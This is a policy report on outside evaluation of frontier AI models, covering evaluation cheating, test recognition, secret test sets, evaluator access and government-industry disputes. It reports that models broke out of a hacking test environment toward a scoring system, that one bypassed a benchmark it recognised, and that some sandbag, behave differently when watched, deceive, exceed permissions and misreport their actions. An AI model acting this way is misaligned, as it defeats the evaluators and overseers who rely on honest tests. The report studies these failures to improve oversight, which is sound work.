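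CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the centre now runs coding tests offline and, in hacking tests, lets models install software but visit only approved sites. The centre also rewrote its rules, one of which had forbidden models to look up any additional information about a software weakness, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code.

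CAISI's staff learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had been giving models internet access on SWE-bench Verified while others had not. The benchmark's documentation contained no rule on internet access. Public rules for each benchmark would settle such questions and make it easier to define cheating.

Cutting off the internet may not be enough for models that are good at hacking. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a hacking benchmark, with some safety measures deliberately relaxed, broke out of their test environment and into another organisation's systems. OpenAI first said that the models had reached an answer key, while independent investigators concluded that the models had aimed at the scoring system. The investigators also found altered transcripts, so the record of a run can be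 unreliable too.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from evaluations and from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three developers of closed models did better than its predecessors. The models might recognize tests less often when nobody asks, and the real conversations came from public collections that may not resemble a company's usual traffic.

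Publishing a test probably makes it easier for models to recognise. Models can learn about well-known evaluations from their training data, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that this knowledge may make them act more safely even when they never mention a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a public test of web research, and then bypassed it. The effect on a total score can be small. When Anthropic found three more BrowseComp answers that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached by unintended routes, the model's best single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

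Evidence is mixed on how models behave when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it did not. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the most obviously dangerous tasks could both look like tests and prompt caution. In one episode the model suspected that the "correct" behaviour was to refuse, decided that the test probably called for pouring the liquid anyway, and poured it.

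Researchers have also edited models' written reasoning to add or remove suspicions of being tested. In some experiments this changed how often models acted covertly, and in others it barely affected their answers. Evaluators mostly rely on written reasoning to spot these suspicions, and Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing them. Results are least reliable for tests of a model's tendencies, because good behaviour in a test the model has recognised is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Ability tests are more reliable, unless the model underperforms on purpose or searches for the answers.

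### Publishing the method and withholding the items

Evaluators can keep much of the benefit of a public standard by publishing the method and keeping the questions private. In July 2026 NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, which is separate from CAISI, launched a voluntary programme of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. Outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task, and developers submit models (NIST, 2026). Every model gets the same data, measures and scoring. The first three tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

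The programme started with results from a single model. Its public leaderboard will name each model and give its scores with a measure of their uncertainty. NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks, and warns in its *FAQs* that scores on the current few may not carry over to new ones.

NIST has tested face recognition software in this way for two decades. In 2006 it tested all participants with the same method, on images that developers had not seen. By 2019 its main collection had 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. Developers sent in software that fitted a standard interface, and NIST published the accuracy results under their names. The procedure was public. Before the 2010 round, NIST published two drafts of the test plan for comment and released sample images, so developers could prepare for the format without being able to memorise the test faces.

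Keeping test questions secret is harder with language models. NIST could run the face recognition software on its own computers, but companies usually offer their best language models only through their own servers, so an evaluator has to send the company every question. The company could instead hand over the model, which it guards closely, or promise not to keep the questions. NIST says it will protect both data and models under the government's rules for sensitive unclassified information.

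Hiding the questions also closes only one of the five routes to contamination that Angulo and colleagues identify. If the testing firm bases its secret questions on published chemistry papers, a model may have been trained on those papers. If a question asks for a prediction, the training data may already include the outcome. A new question can follow such a familiar pattern that answering it takes no real chemistry, and an agent may find the answer during the test. NIST's use of original data should help with the problem of published papers.

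The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the items. FutureHouse found wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI found broken problems in SWE-bench Pro, because both could read the items. If 30% of a hidden test were broken, only its keeper could find out, and the keeper might choose not to check. Everyone also has to trust the keeper to guard the items and treat developers equally, so the keeper's independence matters more than that of an evaluator whose work anyone can repeat.

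The keeper of a hidden test can let outside experts inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and can publish old questions when it replaces them. CAISI suggests sharing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks while keeping the rest hidden. If the public and hidden tasks are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public ones has probably seen them before.

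### What can safely be public

Most of a standard can be public, even when the test is secret.

| Part | Publish? | Reason or precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and purpose | Yes | Readers can judge whether the test suits their needs |
| Protocol, including rules on tools and internet access | Yes | Evaluators can run the test in the same way |
| Software | Yes, except item-specific grading checks | The checks can give away the answers |
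| Sample items | Yes | Evaluators must leave them out of the scored test |
| Results, with margins of error | Usually | Detailed results on dangerous abilities may need limits |
| Scored items, answers and worked solutions | Not while the test is in use | Approved reviewers can see them on request |
| Transcripts | Only for items that are already public | They contain the questions and often the answers |
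| Dangerous biological or hacking material | Not while it could help someone cause harm | Retiring the test doesn't make the material safe |

*M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, keeps its test set private but publishes a leaderboard and a few examples that are not in the live test. Developers can use the examples to tune their models to the format, but they all get the same chance to do so, and a model is less likely to lose marks for answering in the wrong format.

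Tests that contain dangerous material need to stay secret for different lengths of time. A hacking task built on a software weakness becomes much less dangerous once people have installed the fix, so evaluators can often publish it later. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus have no equivalent fix, and a good answer key for a test on that subject would be a laboratory guide. Results can be sensitive too. An overall score reveals little, but a list of the steps on which a model outperforms experts would show a malicious user which steps to ask it about.

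## How evaluators without legal powers get access to models

AISI and CAISI can write their own tests and keep the questions secret, but they need a developer's permission to run the tests on an unreleased model. The developer also decides which version to provide, for how long, and what to tell them about it. These terms limit what an evaluator can conclude, even from a good test.

### What an evaluator needs

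Suppose a ministry concerned about nerve agents asks a government institute to test an unreleased model. The developer offers four days of access through a chat window, with all the model's usual safeguards in place.

A four-day evaluation period is not unusually short. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The time outside evaluators get before a release can range from none to more than 20 working days.

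A short test can miss something that a model does only occasionally. If an agent completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, ten runs will all fail about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). An evaluator would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Evaluators also need time to improve their prompts and fix their own software, and one who stops early may report that a model can't do something it could do with better prompts or more runs. A rushed evaluation can also overstate a model's abilities, because nobody has time to check the transcripts for cheating.

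Safeguards are a bigger problem because they can hide what a model knows. Suppose a model could answer 70% of the institute's chemistry questions but refuses 60% of them, whether or not it knows the answer. It will score 28%, the same as a much weaker model that can answer only 28% of the questions and refuses none. To find out what the model knows, the institute needs a version that the developer has trained not to refuse, and the developer must also switch off any separate programs that block dangerous requests. AISI has had this kind of access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 without the hacking safeguards that the company puts on its general-release models.

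The ministry would want results from the model both with and without its safeguards, since ordinary customers get only the version with safeguards but a thief could use the model without them. If the institute has only the version with safeguards, it has to break them itself, and if it fails, the reason may be only that its staff aren't very good at breaking safeguards.

Reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers, help the institute judge whether a model answered wrongly because it didn't know the chemistry or because it decided to hold back. Apollo Research relied on traces in its sandbagging test of GPT-5.5. Traces are an incomplete record, but an evaluator who sees only the final answers has even less evidence.

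Technical information matters for similar reasons. The institute can't judge whether the model had already seen the test questions if it doesn't know what was in the training data. The developer's own test results would help the institute find blind spots and check its set-up. The institute should also ask whether it has the version that customers will get, because if the developer keeps training the model after the test, the results will describe an earlier version.

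Finally, the institute needs the freedom to publish. At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November 2026, the MP Liam Byrne told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) has no details of the cuts. They may have protected trade secrets or dangerous material, or spared the company embarrassment. Readers of a redacted report usually can't tell why material was removed. An evaluator can reduce this problem by marking each cut and stating whether the missing material would change the conclusions.

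Most of these gaps make a model look less dangerous than it is, so a worrying result from a limited test is stronger evidence than a reassuring one, provided that someone has checked for cheating. If the institute gets a workable recipe out of a guarded model in four days, the model can certainly produce one, but the ministry learns fairly little if the institute gets nothing.

### Access levels and the EU's "appropriate" access

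Evaluators often report having "access" to a model without explaining what kind. Charnock and colleagues propose a common vocabulary that distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed.

With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes the reasoning traces. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal data, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access is complete, so the evaluator can also inspect the calculations inside the model and fine-tune it (train it further on new examples).

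The extra data can make a test more precise. In the paint company's chemistry test, the variance was 0.11 between questions and 0.05 between tries at the same question. If the questions were multiple-choice and the model answered immediately, the institute could read the model's probability of choosing the right option instead of sampling answers, which would remove the variance between tries. With 50 questions, the standard error would fall from 5.7 points to √(0.11/50), or 4.7 points, the same as if the institute had asked each question infinitely many times. This method works less well for long written answers, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways.

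Evaluators fine-tune a model to find out what it could do if someone retrained it for a harmful purpose. This matters most for a model whose weights the public can download or a hostile state might steal.

Charnock and colleagues combine the kinds of access into three levels and match each to a phrase in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Where it might suit | Phrase in the EU Code |
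|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in ability | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result | "more innovative" |

Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Under the Code, "appropriate" can mean any of the three phrases in the last column, but the Code does not specify what they require in practice. Matching the phrases to AL1 to AL3 is the researchers' interpretation, which they expect to change as practice improves. Until regulators decide what the phrases require, a company could offer a chat window and a short description of its model and argue that this is best practice.

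The right level for a model also depends on how much more capable it is than the last one. Nobody knows this at the start, and finding it out is part of the evaluator's job. In practice, the choice of level would depend on the developer's early tests. It would be safer to begin with AL2 for any major release and ask the developer to justify anything less.

The levels also don't specify which safeguards were on during testing. Charnock and colleagues treat tests of a model without safeguards as black-box access, since the evaluator still only sends prompts and reads answers. Two institutes could therefore both report AL1 even if one tested the public version and the other tested a version that never refuses. A report should state both the access level and which safeguards were on.

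AEF-1, a separate standard for outside evaluations, requires that evaluators have "sufficient technical access" for what they are assessing. It is as vague as the Code about methods, but it links the access required to the claim being assessed. Four days with a chat window with safeguards on might be enough to support a claim about how the product treats ordinary customers, but it would not be enough to show that the model can't help anyone make a nerve agent.

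Evaluators of open-weight models have fewer of these problems, because they can run a downloaded model however they like. But by then everyone else can download it too, so the tests come too late to influence its release.

### Why developers hold back

A developer can have good reasons for refusing deeper access. Outsiders can work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities. An evaluator who studies the programs that block dangerous requests learns how to get around them. A dishonest evaluator could use an unguarded model for a real attack. Evaluators who work with several companies may also accidentally pass know-how from one to another.

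Other industries let auditors see sensitive material under controls that AI companies could copy, such as accounts that expire, logs of everything the auditor does, and reading rooms for documents that can't leave the building. A developer can also build an interface that lets an evaluator use some grey-box and white-box methods without getting a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues think these measures can probably deal with most of the risk.

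That is plausible for grey-box access, but the tools for deeper access are less mature. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that hides the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer, still needs all parties to be online at once. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops such privacy tools. Some of the older remedies also have drawbacks. A non-disclosure agreement, for example, protects a company's secrets but can also stop the evaluator from publishing what the public most needs to know.

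Deeper access also takes up the developer's staff time, often in the busy weeks before a launch. A company can appoint one person to deal with evaluators, and both sides can save time by following a common standard instead of negotiating each test from scratch. In 2024, news outlets reported that companies were withholding early access while they waited for common testing rules. A shared protocol would remove that reason for withholding access, even if it was only an excuse.

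### What the voluntary agreements promise

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) access to models began with pledges that leading companies made to the British government in 2023. AISI has since made some written agreements, including a memorandum with Google DeepMind on joint research, which it describes as deepening their partnership. Neither the pledges nor the agreements give AISI a right to access models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI relies on the companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change this.

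The American agreements are more formal. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed memorandums of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. The companies promised access to new models before and after public release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. Such memorandums normally record what the parties intend to do, without creating duties that a court would enforce. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

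CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and now has agreements with five large American developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the purpose as testing before release and other research. CAISI may also assess models after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* summarises the terms, under which developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Supplying such a version appears to be optional, but an evaluator can't measure a dangerous ability properly without one.

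Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the terms without mentioning a minimum testing period, a right for CAISI to publish its findings, or a penalty for a company that withdraws. CAISI's recent published evaluations cover only Chinese models, though this may be due more to its remit than to any limit in the agreements.

The White House has built a second voluntary scheme on top of these agreements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which the government may vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), officials reviewed the details with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August and had no plans to publish them. Outsiders therefore can't check what a model has to do to satisfy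 the government, or whether the government treats every company alike, so the framework lacks most of the benefits of a shared standard.

"Voluntary" also means something different in the United States than in Britain. On 12 June the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from all users until the end of the month, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Mythos 5 then returned only to American organisations that the government had approved. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. By July, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), the administration was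 dictating which companies could use new models.

CAISI has no legal power over developers, but an American company that refuses it access knows that another part of the same department can restrict the company's products. AISI's most important partners are based in another country, and Britain has not used any comparable power over them.

### The dispute over AISI's access in 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved partners only. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the company had declined to submit the model to AISI for testing before release. This had not happened with an Anthropic model before. In its announcement, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic described the model as "only available to a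 set of US organisations" and said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

Britain's Cabinet Office responded that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic. AISI still had access to at least one American company's models, since it tested OpenAI's new Astra model in the week that Mythos 5.1 came out.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) describes *Politico*'s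 two sources as a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. On 25 September a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering the models released that week. AISI could presumably have used the public versions through an ordinary account, but it would have missed the chance to test them before release, and public accounts don't give access to models with the safeguards switched off.

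The administration official gave *Politico* two reasons. The US wanted to be sure its own systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, and it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* also reports, in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), that Trump had objected to "globalist" organisations interfering in the development of American models, though this was a general complaint and may have had little to do with this request.

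The security argument is reasonable. A model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous to share before people have fixed the flaws, and each extra organisation with access is another place from which it could leak. But AISI is a government body of a close ally, and it had tested a Chinese model jointly with CAISI only two months earlier. Testing in sequence also leaves AISI no time before release if the American review takes the full 30 days and the company releases the model straight afterwards. Both institutes could have 30 days if they tested in parallel.

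On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision. According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), AISI could again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, as of the next day, representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters' questions. Neither article names a model that AISI then received.

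Much of this story depends on unnamed officials, and some parts have better support than others.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations | Anthropic's own announcement |
| AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1 | AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged it |
| The White House asked both companies to hold models back | A senior US official spoke to *Politico*, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
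| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | *Politico* reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed; the company declined to comment |
| OpenAI withheld models too | No confirmation; OpenAI declined to comment |
| The White House dropped the request | The *Telegraph*'s report, without immediate comment from the White House or the companies |

The link between the request and Mythos 5.1 is the least certain part. Butcher and Kommersant both imply that the request came first and Anthropic then cut AISI off. But Anthropic launched the model more than three weeks before anyone reported a request. The White House may have asked privately in August, which would fit the official's remark about a standing policy. Or Anthropic may have kept to the restrictions on Mythos 5, which had been available only to approved American organisations since the end of June. AISI's test of Astra in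 early September doesn't settle the matter, because the US government may already have finished its own review of that model.

The usual figure for the length of the interruption is also imprecise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that the companies' access arrangements with AISI were back in place after 17 days, which is the time between the *Politico* report of 24 September and the *Telegraph* report of 11 October. If the interruption began with the launch of Mythos 5.1, it lasted at least 40 days for Anthropic's models. It may never have taken effect for OpenAI's models.

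Even on the most cautious reading, AISI's access depended on consent, and a foreign government could interrupt it. The White House could do so with a request, without a new law or a formal order, and AISI had no legal right to invoke in response. The companies had accepted British tests for years, and Anthropic mentioned wider access to come in its announcement, so the episode doesn't show that they wanted to avoid the tests. Even a company that is willing to be tested may be unable or unwilling to defy its own government.

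### Would a legal right have been better?

Defenders of voluntary terms can point out that such terms produced results quickly. The US institute had its first two agreements nine months after the Bletchley summit, and that autumn it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AISI. Three years after the summit, Britain still has no law requiring developers to provide access. If AISI had waited for one, it would have spent those years testing public models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's early access with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

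Voluntary terms are also easier to update than laws. A law drafted in 2023 might have guaranteed access through a chat window for a set number of days but omitted reasoning traces, which became important only when models began to write long chains of reasoning before answering. CAISI renegotiated its first two agreements in less than two years. Companies might also treat a legal minimum as the most they need to offer, and become less willing to hand over unguarded versions or answer informal questions.

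These are good arguments for starting with voluntary access, but weaker ones for relying on it indefinitely. A government can accept the access companies offer now and legislate in case they stop. The law could require "appropriate" access and leave the details to a technical standard that experts revise every year, which would avoid most of the problem with outdated rules.

However, a British law would have only partly solved the problem in September. Bills that require access could let Britain fine a company or keep its model off the British market, but they couldn't make an American company hand over a model that its own government had told it to keep in the United States. The company would probably obey Washington and sell to Britain later, or not at all. Legal powers protect an evaluator much better from a reluctant company than from a foreign government. When Washington objects, Britain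 needs to reach an understanding with it, and Narayan's lobbying seems to have worked where a statute might not have.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude instead that AISI should depend less on early access. They want it to spend more effort on shared software such as Inspect, requirements for private testing firms, and research into verifying what AI systems and their developers are doing. This would make AISI more resilient, but it wouldn't replace tests of unreleased models, because even with better software, someone still has to test a model before release to find its dangerous abilities in time.

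The British government is still trying to obtain more access by consent. At the hearing on 30 November, Andy Burnham proposed that independent experts should check how developers manage their risks, and suggested that they might work inside the companies. An evaluator working at the developer's office could watch a model during training, read its reasoning traces and question the engineers, without the weights leaving the building. That would solve many of the problems with time and information, but it would also make the evaluator more dependent on the developer. The terms would therefore have to state in advance who chooses the experts, what they may publish, and what happens if the company or its government asks them to leave.

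## What evaluators can change without power to compel

AISI and CAISI can't order a developer to fix, delay or withdraw a model, so to change anything they must persuade someone who can act on their findings. They can report a flaw to the developer in private, publish a result, help large buyers set conditions, or give ministers and legislators evidence for new rules. Each of these has happened at least once.

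### Private reports and fixes before release

In an opinion article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Marta Granados Hernández reports that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before the model's release in 2025. The article gives no details of the flaws, and "develop biological weapons" probably claims too much. Someone who gets past a model's safeguards obtains answers, but it would take a human uplift study to show whether those answers are enough to make a weapon.

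Private reports work because they suit both sides. The developer gets free expert testing and avoids a scandal, and fixing a safeguard usually costs much less than delaying a launch. AISI gets a safer product without a public fight. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of dozens of vulnerabilities comes from the annual report of AISI's parent department.

Two institutes that test a model separately could estimate how many flaws remain in it, which a count of repaired flaws doesn't show. Suppose AISI finds 12 flaws and CAISI finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. CAISI found half of the flaws AISI found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 20. The two institutes found 16 between them, so about 4 remain undiscovered. Teams with similar methods tend to find the same flaws, however, which makes the estimate too low.

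Fixing flaws one at a time may also leave the underlying weakness in place. According to CEPA's article, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so either developers have not learned to prevent such gaps or AISI's attacks have improved as fast as their defences. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is a trick that works on many different forbidden requests.

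This approach stops working when a fix would be expensive or the developer disagrees about the danger. AISI can repeat its warning, but the developer decides whether to act on it before launch.

### A public report: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. AISI published its own results within a week.

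According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated takeover of a whole company network, and did so in three of its ten runs. It completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16.

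Three complete takeovers against none is weaker evidence than it looks. If two equally capable models had three successes between them in 20 runs, one of them would get all three about 21% of the time. The average number of steps and the results on the separate exercises are better evidence that Mythos Preview was more capable.

The model failed in Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the test didn't show what it could do with the industrial equipment. Because the simulations had no active defenders, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, as it later did for Kimi K3. People left out these limits as the news spread. CEPA's article describes AISI's evaluation as a warning that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure".

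Anthropic had already restricted the model, so the evaluation did not cause that decision. The evaluation gave outsiders an independent check on a claim they might otherwise have dismissed as advertising. AISI also used the results to urge organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep comprehensive logs. There seem to be no figures on how many organisations did any of this because of the report.

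Public results also go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version of Mythos completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Anyone who had used the April result to reassure a power station operator would have had to withdraw the advice.

A report published after a model's launch can't stop the model from reaching the public. On 28 September, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched earlier that month, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In such an attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Buyers could take the finding into account only if they knew about it and had a suitable alternative.

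### Conditions set by buyers

A large buyer needs no new law to refuse to pay for a model that fails a test. In March 2026, CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the US government. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help develop evaluations for USAi, a secure platform where federal agencies try out and adopt AI systems.

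The evaluations should cover performance, security and how well a model works in officials' real tasks. CAISI and GSA also plan to write guidelines for assessing models before use and to provide tools that measure performance afterwards. GSA says agencies will get checklists and help choosing and interpreting benchmarks, which it hopes will keep them from duplicating each other's work.

So far the agreement covers how to test models. Neither announcement mentions a minimum score, or requires agencies to run the tests or reject models that do badly. An agency could follow all the guidance, learn that an AI office assistant obeys malicious instructions hidden in emails, and buy it anyway. GSA's stated goals include faster adoption, which gives agencies a reason not to set strict requirements.

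Britain already has a purchasing condition of this kind for ordinary computer security. Since 2014 the government has required suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate for some contracts, and AISI now encourages organisations to demand it throughout their supply chains. A similar clause for AI would have to specify the test and its version, the score a model must reach, and who retests the model when the developer updates it.

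Buyers mostly care about risks to themselves, though. A tax office would want to know whether an assistant leaks taxpayers' records, but it has little reason to pay for a test of whether the same model could help someone make a nerve agent. A government can still adopt a policy of making that test a condition of its contracts, and the developer can then decide whether the contracts are worth it.

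### Evidence for lawmakers

On 22 September 2026 the British Prime Minister committed the government to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and openly. Three weeks later, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) drew on three years of testing to set out the practices the institute thought developers most urgently needed. The institute argued that risks now appear while companies are still developing a model, so a test just before release may come too late.

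AISI hopes these practices will later contribute to formal standards, but says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers. Three years of evaluations have helped to produce a promise of standards but no law. It is hard to tell how much the evaluations mattered, because ministers were also following the alarming news.

Evidence can take effect much faster when it reaches an authority that already has power. The Amazon researchers who got around Claude Fable 5's safeguards had no more power over Anthropic than AISI does, but the US Commerce Department acted on their finding. But an authority can also use a finding to justify a restriction it wanted for other reasons.

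### Who decided on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

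Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two internal evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it accurately reported its actions. Worse results on either are especially serious in a model meant to work unsupervised. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected the model to improve most at handling tasks without human help.

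The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch because of its own tests. It also shows how much of the process a developer controls. OpenAI chose the evaluations, set the passing threshold and judged the results. It could have released the same model with the same scores if it had set a lower threshold. The company confirmed the cancellation only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it.

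AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra on the day of the cancellation. In both sets of tests, models exceeded their authority, but there is no public evidence that AISI's work influenced OpenAI's decision about the newer model.

OpenAI's control was normal for the industry. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an organisation of leading developers, describes how its members work. Each company judges whether its model has reached a dangerous level of ability, adds safeguards if it has, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside assessors can check the company's tests, run their own, or supply expertise it lacks, but the company decides when and how deeply to involve them. The forum sees outside assessments as a complement to internal safety work and acknowledges that their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

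### What crash tests achieved

Outside AI, some testers have had a large influence without power over manufacturers. Euro NCAP, a car-testing programme backed by European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, published its first star ratings in 1997. Manufacturers objected that its criteria were too severe for any car ever to earn four stars, then the maximum. Volvo's S40 earned four stars about five months later. The Rover 100 got one star, its sales collapsed, and Rover soon stopped making it.

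The ratings also agree reasonably well with the outcomes of real crashes. In 2010 Anders Kullgren, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall compared them with Swedish records of two-car crashes. People in five-star cars had a 68% lower risk of fatal injury than people in two-star cars, plus or minus 32 percentage points. Their risk of any injury was only 10% lower, but that estimate was much more precise. In the US, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found that drivers of cars with its top rating in a frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with its lowest rating.

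These figures show that the tests measure something real, but not how much of the improvement in car safety the ratings caused, because governments were tightening the law at the same time. From 1998, for example, new types of car in the European Union had to pass a similar frontal crash test.

Manufacturers also designed cars for the test. In 2012 the American institute began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier, and companies strengthened that corner. Four years later, the institute tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one did well. The institute could discover this and then start rating the passenger's side because it buys cars from dealers and can crash them however it likes.

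An AI institute can likewise test a public model without permission, but AISI and CAISI mostly want to test models before release and with safeguards switched off. Car ratings also rely on a shared procedure and scale, so a buyer can compare two cars in a few seconds. Regulators supplement the ratings by setting a legal minimum that covers even cars whose ratings few people would check, and in the US they can force a manufacturer to recall a dangerous car.

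A safer car protects its buyer, whereas safeguards against biological weapons mainly protect other people. Euro NCAP faced a smaller version of this problem with its separate score for protecting pedestrians. Manufacturers did little about that score for years, and paid more attention after 2009, when the programme made it part of the overall rating. An AI rating that combined usefulness with public safety might work similarly, but evaluators would have to decide how much a strength in one could offset a weakness in the other.

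### What accident investigators achieved

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes. It can't ground an aircraft, fine a railway or write a safety rule. But it has legal powers to investigate, including by demanding documents and testimony, so it doesn't depend on a company's goodwill for evidence. The Department of Transportation must answer the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses.

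Regulators, companies and others have acted favourably on more than 80% of the board's recommendations, by its own count. That is impressive for a body that can't enforce anything, but the figure doesn't measure lives saved. The board also decides which responses are acceptable, and it may avoid recommending changes that have no chance of being adopted.

Persuasion can be slow, as the National Transportation Safety Board's campaign for automatic train control shows. The board began calling for the technology after two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969. Congress required it on many lines in 2008, after a collision killed 25 people in California, and railways finished installing it in 2020. The board counts about 150 accidents between 1969 and 2020 that the technology could have prevented. Those accidents killed about 300 people.

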